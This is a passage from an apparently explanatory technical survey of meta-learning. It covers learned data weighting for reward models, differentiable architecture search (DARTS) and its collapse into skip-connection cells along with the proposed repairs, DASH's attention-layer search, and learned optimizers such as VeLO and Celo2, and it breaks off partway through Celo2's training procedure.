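The outer loop can pursue a goal that works badly as an ordinary training loss. In one experiment in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, the goal was for a reward model to rank chatbots in the same order as human voters, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match. Ordinary training on pairs of responses gave a correlation of 0.541, and training directly on a smooth version of the ranking measure gave 0.325. Keeping the ordinary loss and using the ranking measure to choose the data weights gave 0.625. The reward model seems to learn better from individual pairs, with the ranking measure used to decide how much each pair counts.

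*Value-Based Pre-Training With Downstream Feedback* (Ke and Fanti, 2026) uses an outer loop to change what the model is trained to predict, rather than which text it trains on. A language model normally learns to give all its probability to the word that comes next. Here, a small designer network can move some of that target probability to other words the model predicts as likely. The designer network learns to do this from 1,024 problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. The language model never trains on those problems.

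To avoid differentiating through the whole training run, the designer tries to increase the dot product of the gradient on the GSM8K problems and the gradient on the altered training text. The dot product is a one-step estimate of how much the next update will help with GSM8K, so this method could have short-horizon bias.

Ke and Fanti gave their method and ordinary training the same amount of time on the same hardware. GSM8K accuracy rose from 19.2% to 22.7% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 59.0% with 4 billion, and from 65.3% to 66.2% with 7 billion. The gain with 7 billion parameters is smaller than the typical variation between baseline runs. A newer 0.5-billion-parameter model improved by 7.4 points, but that result comes from a single run.

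Other tests on the 4-billion-parameter model weaken the case for the method. Replacing the GSM8K gradient with random numbers reduced accuracy to 54.3%, so the designer depended on relevant feedback. But training the model partly on its own predictions, with no feedback, produced nearly half of the full gain, raising accuracy to 57.6%. When the researchers removed training text that closely resembled the test problems, the method's advantage fell from 2.5 points to 0.8.

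### How well the choices transfer

Data weighting would be much more useful if developers could learn the weights on a small model and reuse them on a large one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* tested this by learning weights with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and using them unchanged to train reward models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Weighted training beat unweighted training at every size. A weighting rule learned from a pool based on 45,000 human preferences also beat unweighted training when the researchers applied it to all 155,577 preferences.

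The ranking experiment measured how much a rule loses on new data. A rule learned from 50,000 pairs and applied to 92,000 raised the correlation from 0.648 to 0.915, almost as high as the 0.925 from weights learned separately for each pair.

These tests all used Qwen2.5 models for reward modelling, and the new human preferences came from Arena, like the old ones. The tests across model sizes compared the transferred weights with no weights, so they don't show how much better weights learned on the 7-billion-parameter model itself would have been.

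DataRater's choices also carried over to models of other sizes. Calian and colleagues used scores learned with 400-million-parameter models to train models with 50 million to one billion parameters, and results improved in 73 of 84 comparisons across sizes, datasets and tests. The best share of data to discard was the same at every size, so a developer could find it with the smallest model. But all the models had the same basic architecture, and each dataset had its own DataRater. It is still unknown whether the method can use much larger models in its inner loop while updating all their weights.

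Other attempts to learn a scoring network have gone badly, partly because raising one example's weight can lower the others'. If the weights have to add up to 1, an example gains weight only when it helps the target more than the current weighted average does. As the best examples gain weight, that average rises and more of the others start to lose weight. In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, Du, Zhao and Li (2026) prove that a single example would eventually take all the weight if each example's usefulness stayed constant. In their experiments with image classifiers, one example in a batch of 64 or 256 took between 5% and 25% of the total weight, so the meta-gradient depended heavily on a few examples and became very noisy. A basic version of the method did no better than training on everything. With larger batches and more information about each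 example, it did 5.5% better on average.

Du, Li and Yang (2026), in *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, trained scoring networks with the objective of ScaleBiO, an earlier method that approximates the bilevel problem without differentiating through training. They then tested the networks on unseen data. When they planted a misleading clue that worked in the original data and was reversed in the new data, the network's accuracy at separating safe from unsafe examples fell to 32% on the new data.

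Their alternative trains one model on the pool and another on both the pool and the target set. An example gets a high score if the second model has a much lower loss on it than the first. A network then learns to predict these scores. In the test with the misleading clue, this method reached 85%. Du and colleagues also used it to choose instruction data for Llama-2-7B, where it learned from 50,000 examples and selected from 197,000. The resulting model averaged 26.5 on mathematics and coding, compared with 22.5 using the ScaleBiO network and 21.5 using random selection.

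This comparison shows that a developer can learn a transferable rule for choosing data without computing a meta-gradient. It doesn't contradict the successful transfer between reward models, because it didn't include exact meta-gradients over long segments.

### When the target set is a poor guide

The target loss can fall even if the target set is too small or describes the wrong goal, so neither problem shows up in the outer loop. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* used 3,000 preferences on expert-level questions as a target for weighting all 155,577 training pairs. The first few outer steps improved results on held-out questions, but later ones overfitted the target set, so the researchers used another 100 examples to decide when to stop.

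A small target set can still be valuable if it matches the goal. The same researchers compared ways to use a limited supply of science, mathematics and coding pairs. Setting aside 250 pairs as a target and training on the rest gave a lower held-out loss than training on all the pairs or using them all as a target, regardless of how many pairs were available.

An unrepresentative target set is harder to fix, because collecting more of the same data doesn't help. More than 97% of the text in the Pile is in English, and so was the held-out text that DataRater learned from. DataRater gave some of its lowest scores to text in other languages. Those scores may be sensible for learning the Pile quickly, but they would be wrong for a developer who wanted a multilingual model. Calian and colleagues warn that the same mechanism could devalue text about groups of people who are underrepresented in the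 target set.

A narrow target can also damage abilities that it doesn't measure. When Ke and Fanti used only school mathematics as feedback, their 0.5-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.1% to 35.0%, about as many points as the model had gained in mathematics. The scores of the 4-billion and 7-billion-parameter models hardly changed.

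## Differentiable architecture search and its collapse into trivial networks

Unlike the weight of a training example, the choice of whether to include a layer is discrete, so researchers can't optimize it directly with gradients. They instead use continuous relaxation, which replaces a choice with a weighted mixture of all the options. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) introduced the best-known method of this kind, differentiable architecture search.

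### A cell made of mixtures

DARTS searches for a small block of layers called a cell. People decide how many cells to stack and how to connect them. In the version for classifying images, a cell receives the outputs of the two previous cells and contains four nodes. Each node takes input from both of those outputs and from every earlier node, so the cell has 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 connections. Each connection has eight options:

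- four kinds of convolution, which slides a small grid of trained weights across the image
- two kinds of pooling, which replaces each value with the average or maximum of the values around it
- a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged
- "zero", which means no connection.

Each network uses two cell designs, one of which shrinks the image. In a finished cell, each node keeps only two inputs and applies one operation to each. That leaves about a billion possible versions of each cell, or about 10¹⁸ combinations of the two.

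DARTS gives every option on every connection a score, which makes 224 scores in all. The softmax function turns the scores *α* on one connection into shares that add up to 1:

share of operation *i* = exp(*α*ᵢ) / [exp(*α*₁) + exp(*α*₂) + …].

The connection applies all its operations and adds their outputs in these proportions. The resulting network, called a supernet, contains every possible cell at once.

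Suppose a connection has three possible operations, A, B and C, with scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. The exponentials of the scores are 2.72, 2.23 and 1.22, so the shares are 44%, 36% and 20%. If the operations output 1, 3 and 2 at some point in an image, the connection passes on their weighted average, 1.92.

The derivative of this value with respect to an operation's score is the operation's share times the difference between its output and the mixture. For B, that is 0.36 × (3 − 1.92), or about 0.39. If a higher value at this point would lower the validation loss, gradient descent raises B's score and lowers A's.

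When the search ends, DARTS keeps the operation with the highest score and deletes the others. Here it keeps A, which removes 56% of the mixture and lowers the value passed on from 1.92 to 1. Option C has the lowest score, but its output of 2 is much closer to the mixture's.

DARTS then trains the finished network from scratch, so the new weights can adapt to A, but no later step changes the choice. Liu and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch between the mixture and the final cell, and suggested reducing it by gradually concentrating the shares on one operation during the search.

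### Training the weights and scores together

The search is a bilevel problem, with the scores in the outer loop and the supernet's weights in the inner loop. Training the weights to completion after every change in the scores would take too much compute, so DARTS alternates between the two:

1. Take a trial training step from the current weights *w* to *w*′ = *w* − *ξ* × (gradient of the training loss), where *ξ* is a step size.
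2. Adjust the scores to lower the validation loss at *w*′.
3. Go back to *w*, take an ordinary training step with the new scores, and repeat.

The second-order version of DARTS differentiates through the trial step, so it uses a meta-gradient truncated to one training step. The first-order version sets *ξ* to zero, so it measures how the scores affect the current supernet but ignores how they would change its weights.

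Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first-order and second-order versions with a problem that has one weight, *w*, and one architecture score, *α*. The training loss is (*w* − *α*)² and the validation loss is *αw* − 2*α* + 1. Full training gives *w* = *α*, so the validation loss becomes (*α* − 1)², which is lowest at *α* = 1. The first-order version treats *w* as fixed and calculates a slope of *w* − 2, so it settles at *w* = *α* = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of zero. The second-order version reaches *α* = 1 with a step size of *ξ* = 0.5, because a step of that size takes *w* all the way to *α*. With *ξ* = 0.1, it stops at *α* = 1.67.

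DARTS trains the weights on half of CIFAR-10's training images and the scores on the other half. When Liu and colleagues alternated between updating the weights and the scores but used all the images for both, the final network's error was 4.16%, higher than that of a network they found by random search.

### How much compute the gradient saved

Earlier searches had trained thousands of candidate networks separately. Some used reinforcement learning, in which a controller network proposes architectures and receives a reward when they do well. Others used evolution, which makes random changes to the best architectures found so far. Liu and colleagues compared the results on CIFAR-10 and measured search compute in GPU-days. A GPU-day is the work one graphics processor does in a day.

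| Method | How it searches | Test error | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2.65% | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 2.55% | 3,150 |
| ENAS, repeated by Liu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, shared weights | 2.91% | 4 |
| Random search | Best of 24 random cells | 3.29% | 4 |
| DARTS, first-order | Gradient | 3.00% | 1.5 |
| DARTS, second-order | Gradient | 2.76% | 4 |

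Second-order DARTS came within about 0.2 percentage points of the best earlier results with 500 to 800 times less compute. But the ENAS result suggests that most of this saving didn't come from the gradient. ENAS uses reinforcement learning, but all its candidates share one set of weights, so it doesn't have to train each one from scratch. With the same compute as DARTS, its error was only 0.15 percentage points higher.

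The designs carried over to other data with mixed success. The cell found on CIFAR-10 had an error of 26.7% on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, compared with 26.0% for NASNet-A. Liu and colleagues also searched for a language-model cell on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, and found one with a perplexity of 55.7, better than the 58.3 of a carefully tuned hand-designed network. On a second text collection, WikiText-2, the cell's perplexity was 69.6, worse than the hand-designed network's 65.9.

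### Cells full of skip connections

Researchers soon found search spaces in which DARTS failed badly. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) made this easy to measure by training every cell in a small search space and publishing the results. Each cell has six connections with five options each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. *MIDAS* (Subbotko, 2026) lists an accuracy of 54.3% on CIFAR-10 for the cell that DARTS chooses and 94.4% for the best cell. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes instead of ten, the figures are 15.6% and 73.5%.

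According to *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021), the cell DARTS chooses in this space often contains only skip connections. *RARTS* (2020) ran DARTS on the same set of cells and found that skip connections made up 100% of the chosen operations on CIFAR-10 and an average of 38.9% on CIFAR-100. Skip connections are useful in moderation, and most deep networks contain them, but a cell made only of them has no weights and so can't learn anything.

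Two further results suggest that skip connections cause the failure. DARTS performs well on another benchmark, NAS-Bench-1Shot1, whose three search spaces don't include them. *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022) ran DARTS five times with its usual options and found that test error closely followed the percentage of skip connections. Removing them from the search and adding a fixed number afterwards made the results more stable.

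*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) found that DARTS could fail even in smaller versions of its own search space. In one of these spaces, each connection could be either a convolution or an operation that replaced its input with random noise. DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in the normal cell.

Searching for longer makes the problem worse. *DARTS+* (2019) shows that cells chosen early in a search contain mostly convolutions, while later ones are shallow and full of skip connections. Zela and colleagues saw a similar decline in a space of only 81 architectures, all of which they had already trained. DARTS came close to the best one, but its choices got worse after about 40 passes through the data. The supernet's validation error did not get worse, because the outer loop was still improving the mixture even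 as the cell that would be extracted from it deteriorated.

### Sharp minima

Zela and colleagues linked the failures to the curvature of the validation loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the scores change. They measured the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the scores, which gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Across 24 searches in one search space, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the test error of the chosen architecture.

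Deleting operations moves the network far from the mixture that the search optimized. On the connection with shares of 44%, 36% and 20%, the step to 100%, 0% and 0% has a squared length of 0.48. If the loss is a bowl with curvature *λ* in these shares, the step raises it by 0.24*λ*, which is 0.024 for a curvature of 0.1 and 2.4 for a curvature of 10. Zela and colleagues measured curvature in the scores rather than the shares, but they likewise found that deleting the other operations never caused a large drop in accuracy when the curvature was low.

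They proposed two fixes. The first stops the search when the curvature has grown by more than a third over five passes through the data, and returns the cell from the start of those passes. This lowered the average test error in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset they tried. The second regularizes the supernet's weights more strongly, which keeps the search in flatter regions. In the search space that included noise as an operation, this cut the CIFAR-10 error from 7.20% to 3.56%. It requires running four searches with different regularization strengths and comparing the resulting cells.

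Curvature can warn of a bad choice, but this doesn't explain why the scores favour skip connections in the first place.

### Why a good mixture favours skip connections

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, argue that a high score doesn't mean an operation is valuable. They tested this in a space where each connection could be either a convolution or a skip connection. For each connection, they kept each operation in turn, trained the rest of the supernet until it recovered, and measured the supernet's accuracy. The skip connection had the higher score on 12 of the 14 connections, but the convolution gave better accuracy on half of them.

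Their explanation is that the connections in a supernet gradually refine the same result. In some older networks, each layer does a distinct job, and swapping two layers in each stage of one such network cut its accuracy from 93% to 10%. Swapping two connections in every cell of a DARTS supernet lowered the supernet's accuracy only from 88% to 81%, which suggests that the connections do similar work.

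Suppose, then, that every connection is trying to produce the same ideal output. A skip connection passes on the estimate from earlier in the cell, while a convolution calculates a new one. If their errors are independent, the best mixture weights each by the size of the other's error:

share of skip connection = (convolution's error variance) / (sum of the two error variances).

If the error variance is 1 for the skip connection and 3 for the convolution, the skip connection gets 75% of the weight and the convolution 25%. The mixture's error variance is 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75, lower than that of either operation alone, so the convolution helps despite its low weight.

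The skip connection's estimate is good because earlier convolutions have already improved it. Keeping the higher-scoring option everywhere also removes the convolutions that the estimate depends on. As the supernet trains, these estimates get better, so the scores of skip connections keep rising. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the gap between the scores of skip connections and convolutions grew as the supernet's accuracy improved.

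Their repair ignores the scores when choosing the final cell:

1. Pick a connection at random.
2. Remove each of its operations in turn and measure the supernet's validation accuracy without it.
3. Keep the operation whose removal does the most damage, and delete the others.
4. Train the supernet briefly so that it can recover, then move to another connection.

On NAS-Bench-201, this cut the CIFAR-10 error from 45.7% to 11.89%, using supernets already trained with DARTS. Wang and colleagues then removed the gradient search by giving every operation an equal, fixed share while the supernet trained, and the error fell to 6.20%. In the original DARTS space, learned scores did slightly better, with an error of 2.61% compared with 2.87% for equal shares.

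This is strong evidence that the final choice of operations causes much of the collapse, because the same supernets also contained good cells. It also undermines the case for optimizing the architecture scores by gradient descent. On NAS-Bench-201, DARTS needed the shared weights and a sensible way to compare operations, but optimizing the scores made the result worse.

### A connection with two roles

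*DARTS-* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points to another reason for the high scores. A skip connection is one of the options for the final cell, but it also makes the supernet easier to train. Each layer multiplies the training signal passing back through it by *f* + *β*, where *f* is the layer's own derivative and *β* is the strength of the skip connection around it. If *f* is 0.1, ten layers multiply the signal by 2.6 when *β* is 1, but by 0.006 when *β* is 0.5. Strengthening the skip connections can therefore make a supernet train faster, whether or not the final cell needs them.

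To test this, Chu and colleagues made the strength of the skip connections trainable in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It tended towards 1 whether they started it at 0, 0.5 or 1.

One repair adds a second skip connection alongside every mixture. Its strength starts at a fixed value of 1 and fades to zero by the end of the search. The added connection helps the supernet train in place of the original one, so the original's score can better reflect its value in the final cell. On CIFAR-100, this cut the error from 20.6% to 17.5%. The gain was larger when the search ran directly on ImageNet, where accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary DARTS.

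Other fixes limit the number of skip connections without addressing why their scores rise. DARTS+ stops the search once a normal cell contains two skip connections. *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023) explains that P-DARTS randomly disables skip connections, often at first and less as the search continues. Chu and colleagues object that such rules build in human assumptions about what a good cell looks like. For example, a rule that allows at most two skip connections will reject any better cell that has three.

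### Random search as a rival

A gradient search is useful only if it beats simpler methods that use the same compute. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested DARTS against random search with shared weights. The random search picks a random cell for each training batch and updates only the weights that cell uses. After training, it tests thousands of random cells with the shared weights, without training them individually, and keeps the best.

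On CIFAR-10, random search reached an error of 2.85%, and DARTS reached 2.78% when Li and Talwalkar ran it themselves. Both took about ten GPU-days, including the selection of the best cell. On Penn Treebank, random search reached a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS 55.9, but a second run of random search reached only 56.5. These differences are too small and variable to show which method is better. Li and Talwalkar tuned several settings of their random search, such as the batch size, but they didn't need any derivatives with respect to the architecture.

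Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even simpler baseline, random sampling. Random search tests many architectures and keeps the best, while random sampling draws one and returns it untested (*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, 2019). They trained eight random architectures and eight found by DARTS. On CIFAR-10, the DARTS architectures were only 0.32% more accurate in relative terms, and on a set of sports photographs they were 0.13% less accurate. Seven other search methods also had small or inconsistent advantages.

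The original search space leaves little room for search to improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from it, which averaged 97.03% accuracy and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. First-order DARTS had reached 97.00%. Changing the training recipe, for example by using more kinds of image augmentation and training for longer, raised the accuracy of random architectures by over three percentage points. Replacing the list of operations with a deliberately inferior one lowered average accuracy by only 0.18 points.

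They also found that small differences between architectures are unreliable. When they retrained 32 architectures with different random choices, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.48. Changing the number of cells gave a correlation of 0.54, and some architectures moved 18 places in the ranking. This affects DARTS because it searches with eight cells to save memory and then builds a network of 20.

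### How well the repairs work

The most recent repair is MIDAS, from February 2026, which addresses two other weaknesses. DARTS uses the same shares for every image, although an operation may be useful for some images and not others. It also scores each connection separately, although each node in the finished cell combines exactly two. MIDAS works as follows:

1. Divide each operation's output into square patches and summarize each patch.
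2. In each patch, use small trained networks to measure how well every possible pair of operations matches the node's input.
3. Turn these measurements into probabilities with a softmax function, and average them over the patches.
4. Set each operation's share to the total probability of the pairs that include it.

After the search, MIDAS averages the shares over many training images. For each node, it then keeps the two operations from different inputs with the highest averages.

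The table below compares the repairs by their accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Cause it addresses | NAS-Bench-201 | Original DARTS space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average random architecture | – | – | 97.03% |
| DARTS, second-order | – | 54.30% | 97.24% |
| Stronger regularization | Sharp minima | – | 97.05% |
| Selection by removal | Scores don't measure value | 88.11% | 97.39% |
| Selection by removal, equal shares | Scores don't measure value | 93.80% | 97.13% |
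| Extra skip connection | Skip connections help training | 93.80% | 97.41% |
| MIDAS | Same shares for every image; connections scored separately | 94.21% | 97.42% |
| Best cell | – | 94.37% | Unknown |

On NAS-Bench-201, the repairs recover almost all of the accuracy lost to collapse. In the original DARTS search space, eight years of work have improved on second-order DARTS by about 0.2 points, and one of the 214 random architectures from Yang and colleagues was better than any in the table.

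The repairs may also depend on the search space and the dataset. MIDAS averaged 94.21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it searched with CIFAR-10 images, but 93.00% when it searched with CIFAR-100 images. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) compared popular search methods on 25 combinations of search space and dataset, and found that many conclusions drawn from a few benchmarks didn't hold on others. Subbotko acknowledges that differentiable architecture search still has limited use in practice.

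### Placing attention layers in a language model

A more practical use of continuous relaxation is to decide which layers of a language model should use full attention. In full attention, every token can draw on all earlier tokens, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Window attention covers only a fixed number of preceding tokens, and linear attention compresses everything earlier into a fixed-size summary. Both take less computation, but the model may fail to retrieve a detail from much earlier in the text. Many recent models therefore combine several types of attention.

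Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, published in May, make this choice by gradient for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 36 layers that all use full attention. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a linear-attention replacement for every layer to imitate the original.
2. Freeze all the weights, give each layer a softmax mixture of full, window and linear attention, and optimize only the scores.
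3. Keep the highest-scoring type in each layer, and train the resulting model to match the original's predictions.

The search loss is *D* + *λC*, where *D* measures how much the mixed model's predictions differ from the original's and *C* is the expected resource use of its attention. A full-attention layer counts as 1, a window layer as 0.125 (with a 512-token window and texts of 4,096 tokens), and a linear layer as 0. Increasing *λ* produces a model with fewer resource-intensive layers.

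The search also sharpens the shares gradually, as Liu and colleagues had suggested in 2018. Before applying softmax, it divides the scores by a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.1 during the search. At a temperature of 0.1, scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 give shares of 88%, 12% and almost zero, so the final choice discards 12% of the mixture instead of the 56% it would discard at a temperature of 1. In the searches for the model that uses the fewest resources, this reduced the number of layers in which the leading types had similar shares from nine to four.

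One search chooses among three options for each of 35 layers, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ possible models. The search takes about 20 minutes on one GPU and processes 12.3 million tokens. Chen and colleagues tested the resulting models on RULER, which includes tasks such as finding particular facts in a long text. The original model scored 91.1.

| Approximate attention cost | Full attention evenly spaced | Best earlier method | DASH |
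|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.1 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| 9 | 69.0 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| 18 | 80.3 | 90.6 | 91.4 |

The other scores come from earlier work by a different group. Chen and colleagues also retrained the designs from GA-S2, one of the leading earlier methods, with their own procedure. DASH then had a larger advantage among the designs that use the fewest computing resources, scoring 72.5 with only full and linear attention, compared with 58.1 for GA-S2. Among the designs that use the most, the two were almost equal, at 90.8 and 90.6. Chen and colleagues ran about 50 searches with different values of *λ* and different random choices to obtain the designs they report, so the full search took longer than 20 minutes. It still processed fewer than a billion tokens, while the search for Jet-Nemotron, another language model that mixes attention types, used 200 billion.

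Chen and colleagues also tried a version closer to DARTS, which updated the model's weights during the search. They dropped it because, in pilot runs with two options per layer, it brought no consistent improvement and made the search more complicated or less stable. With frozen weights, there are no training steps to differentiate through, so ordinary backpropagation gives the exact derivative of the search loss and avoids the problems of truncation and chaos. An option also can't raise its score by making the other weights easier to train, as skip connections do in DARTS.

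The disadvantage is that the search evaluates each layer before the final training, and that training might help some arrangements more than others. DASH therefore shows that developers can avoid differentiating through training if they start from an already trained model, but not that they can optimize an architecture by differentiating through it.

### Searching inside a space that people designed

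All these methods use gradients to arrange options that people chose. The arrangement matters a great deal for attention layers, where DASH scored 29 points more than even spacing at the lowest resource use. It matters much less in the original DARTS space, because people had already filled that space with good designs. The largest improvement there came from the training recipe, which the search couldn't change.

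The options also limit what even a perfect search can find. In NAS-Bench-201, the highest accuracy it could reach on CIFAR-10 is 94.37%. Adding options could raise that limit, but the noise experiment shows that a gradient search can go wrong if the new options are bad. People therefore have to choose options varied enough to allow a better network without adding ones that the search can't handle.

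Chen and colleagues list their fixed set of operations as a limitation. Their linear layers use Gated DeltaNet, which other researchers had already published, and the search could decide only where to put it. If someone invents a better kind of attention, a developer can add it to the set, spend a few hours training a version for each layer, and use the same short search to place it.

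## How a neural network is trained to act as an optimizer

Researchers have more freedom when they search for an update rule than when they search for an architecture, because they don't have to list the candidates in advance. An update rule is a function from numbers to numbers, and a neural network can approximate almost any such function. The outer loop can therefore train a neural network, called a learned optimizer, to replace a hand-written rule such as Adam. The network's weights are the meta-parameters.

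### Replacing Adam's formula

Adam applies one fixed formula to every weight. For a weight with gradient *g*, it first updates two running averages:

- *u* = 0.9*u* + 0.1*g*
- *v* = 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*²

Apart from two small corrections, it then subtracts *η* × *u*/√*v* from the weight, where *η* is the learning rate. If recent gradients have all been about 0.02, *u* and √*v* are both about 0.02 and the weight moves by about *η*. If they have alternated between 0.02 and −0.02, *u* is close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

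Most recent learned optimizers keep running averages like these and replace the formula that combines them. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe the standard design. For each weight in the model, it collects 39 numbers, including the weight's value, its gradient, averages of past gradients over roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, an average of squared gradients, similar averages for the weight's row and column in its layer, and the number of steps so far. A network with two hidden layers of four units each turns these features into a direction *d* and a magnitude *m*. The update is

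new weight = old weight − *λ*₁ × *d* × exp(*λ*₂*m*),

where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both fixed at 0.001. The exponential is always positive, so only *d* determines which way the weight moves. If *d* is 1.5 and *m* is 0, the weight moves by 0.0015, and raising *m* to 700 doubles the step. The small constants prevent an untrained network from making wild updates, which keeps the outer loop stable.

This network has only 197 weights, and the same copy handles every weight in the model, so it can be applied to a model of any size without adding meta-parameters. If the network had a single weight *φ* and returned *φ* × *g*, *φ* would be an ordinary learning rate, and training the optimizer would mean tuning that rate by hypergradient.

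### What the outer loop minimizes

The outer loop trains the optimizer on a collection of tasks, each with its own model, data and starting weights. If *θ*(*t*) stands for the model's weights after *t* steps with the learned optimizer, the usual objective is:

minimize over *φ* the average, over tasks and steps, of *L*(*θ*(*t*)),

where *φ* now stands for all the optimizer's weights.

Averaging the loss over steps rewards fast early progress. Suppose one optimizer produces losses of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 over three steps, and another produces 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The first has the lower average, 0.43 compared with 0.57, but most users would prefer the second because they keep only the final model.

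The loss used to train the optimizer also matters. In 2018 experiments, Metz and colleagues trained one optimizer to lower training loss and another to lower validation loss. On new tasks, the first lowered training loss quickly but produced models that did poorly on test data, while the second produced models that did well. Hand-written rules can't target validation loss in this way because their formulas use only training gradients.

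### The first version and its short memory

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) revived interest in learned optimizers. Its optimizer was an LSTM with two layers of 20 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. This one received only the gradient, so it had to compute anything like a running average in its own memory. The same LSTM updated every weight of the model being trained, but it kept a separate memory for each weight.

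They trained the LSTM by backpropagation, using Adam as the outer optimizer. Each inner run lasted 100 steps, but they differentiated through only 20 at a time. This is one reason to count the loss at every step. If only the final loss counted, a window from the middle of the run would contain no loss to differentiate. They also ignored how changing one update changes the gradients at later steps, which let them avoid second derivatives. In the one-weight example with ten training steps, this shortcut gives a derivative with respect to the learning rate that has the right sign but the wrong size (−2.27 instead of −1.35).

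The LSTM trained a small digit classifier faster than Adam and three other standard optimizers, even though the researchers had tuned those optimizers' learning rates. It stayed ahead when they doubled the length of the run, doubled the classifier's width or added a second layer. But it failed when they replaced the classifier's smooth activation function with ReLU. For an image classifier with two kinds of layer, they had to train a separate LSTM for each kind.

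### Why researchers stopped backpropagating

Training an optimizer on 20-step windows does little to favour behaviour whose benefits appear after thousands of steps. Longer windows take more memory, and the 2018 experiments on chaotic training showed that they can make the meta-gradient explode.

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used evolution strategies even though their outer loss had a derivative. This let them use windows of 240 to 360 steps. When progress stalled, they switched to persistent evolution strategies, which account for the effects of earlier windows. To reduce noise in their gradient estimates, they ran the estimates in parallel on 1,024 computers.

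The set of training tasks also grew from a few to about 6,000, including image classifiers, language models and simple mathematical functions. Optimizers trained on more tasks did better on tasks outside the training set. On average, the final optimizer slightly outperformed lightly tuned, hand-designed optimizers, though results varied widely between tasks.

The noise is manageable when the optimizer is small. With 197 weights, the earlier formula gives about 200 pairs of runs per gradient, and the runs are tiny. For larger optimizers, managing the noise takes a lot of compute.

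### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested what much more compute could achieve with VeLO, short for versatile learned optimizer. VeLO has two levels. The lower level is a tiny network that updates individual weights, like the one described above. The upper level is an LSTM with 512 units that runs once for each tensor (a layer's block of weights or biases). It receives summaries of the tensor's gradients, the recent trend in the loss and the fraction of training completed. It then sets the tiny network's weights by mixing a bank of learned versions, and sets an overall step size for the tensor. Even a very large model has far fewer tensors than weights, so the upper network can be large without slowing training much.

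A program generated the training tasks by randomly combining model types, datasets, layer sizes and loss functions. It also altered some tasks, for example by lowering the numerical precision or delaying the gradients. It chose quick tasks more often than slow ones, because running times differed by more than a factor of a thousand. The outer loop rescaled each task's meta-gradient to the same length before averaging, so that tasks with large losses would not dominate the average.

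VeLO was trained to minimize the training loss at the end of a run, so each estimate of the meta-gradient required complete training runs, initially of up to 20,000 steps and later up to 200,000. Its LSTM alone has about two million weights, which made each estimate very noisy, so the researchers averaged over 10,000 to 40,000 tasks per update. Meta-training took about four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil and colleagues estimate that this was ten times the compute used to train the 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3.

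Metz and colleagues then tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each taking less than an hour on one chip. It trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them. On about half, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss, and on 14% it needed more than 16 times as many. A single untuned run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks.

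These results were impressive, but they were for training loss on tasks similar to those VeLO had trained on. VeLO also performed poorly on much larger models. And it isn't entirely free of settings. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that users have to specify the total number of training steps in advance.

### One round of training for Celo2

Later researchers tried to get similar results with far less compute. In *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) first trained an update rule, then froze it and trained a second network to set the step size over time. This took 24 GPU-hours. For Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues dropped the second network and left the learning rate and its schedule to the user. Training the update rule took 4.5 GPU-hours.

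Celo2 learned from four image-classification tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and the everyday objects of CIFAR-10. The researchers shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels so that a small network could learn to classify them quickly. Eight training runs proceeded in parallel, and each round of the outer loop worked as follows:

1. For any run that has just ended, choose a new task, a classifier with random weights, and a length between 100 and 2,000 steps. Shorter lengths are more likely.
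2. Choose a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. Divide the new classifier's starting weights by this factor, and multiply its weights by the same factor whenever it makes a prediction. Its first predictions stay the same, but its gradients change in size, so four tasks can imitate many different ones.
3. Make copies of the learned optimizer with small random changes to its weights.
4. Train the classifiers for 50 steps with these altered optimizers. At each step, compute the gradients and running averages, feed them to the optimizer network, rescale its output to a standard size and update the classifier.
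5. Average the loss over the 50 steps. Use persistent evolution strategies to estimate how the optimizer's weights should change, and update them.
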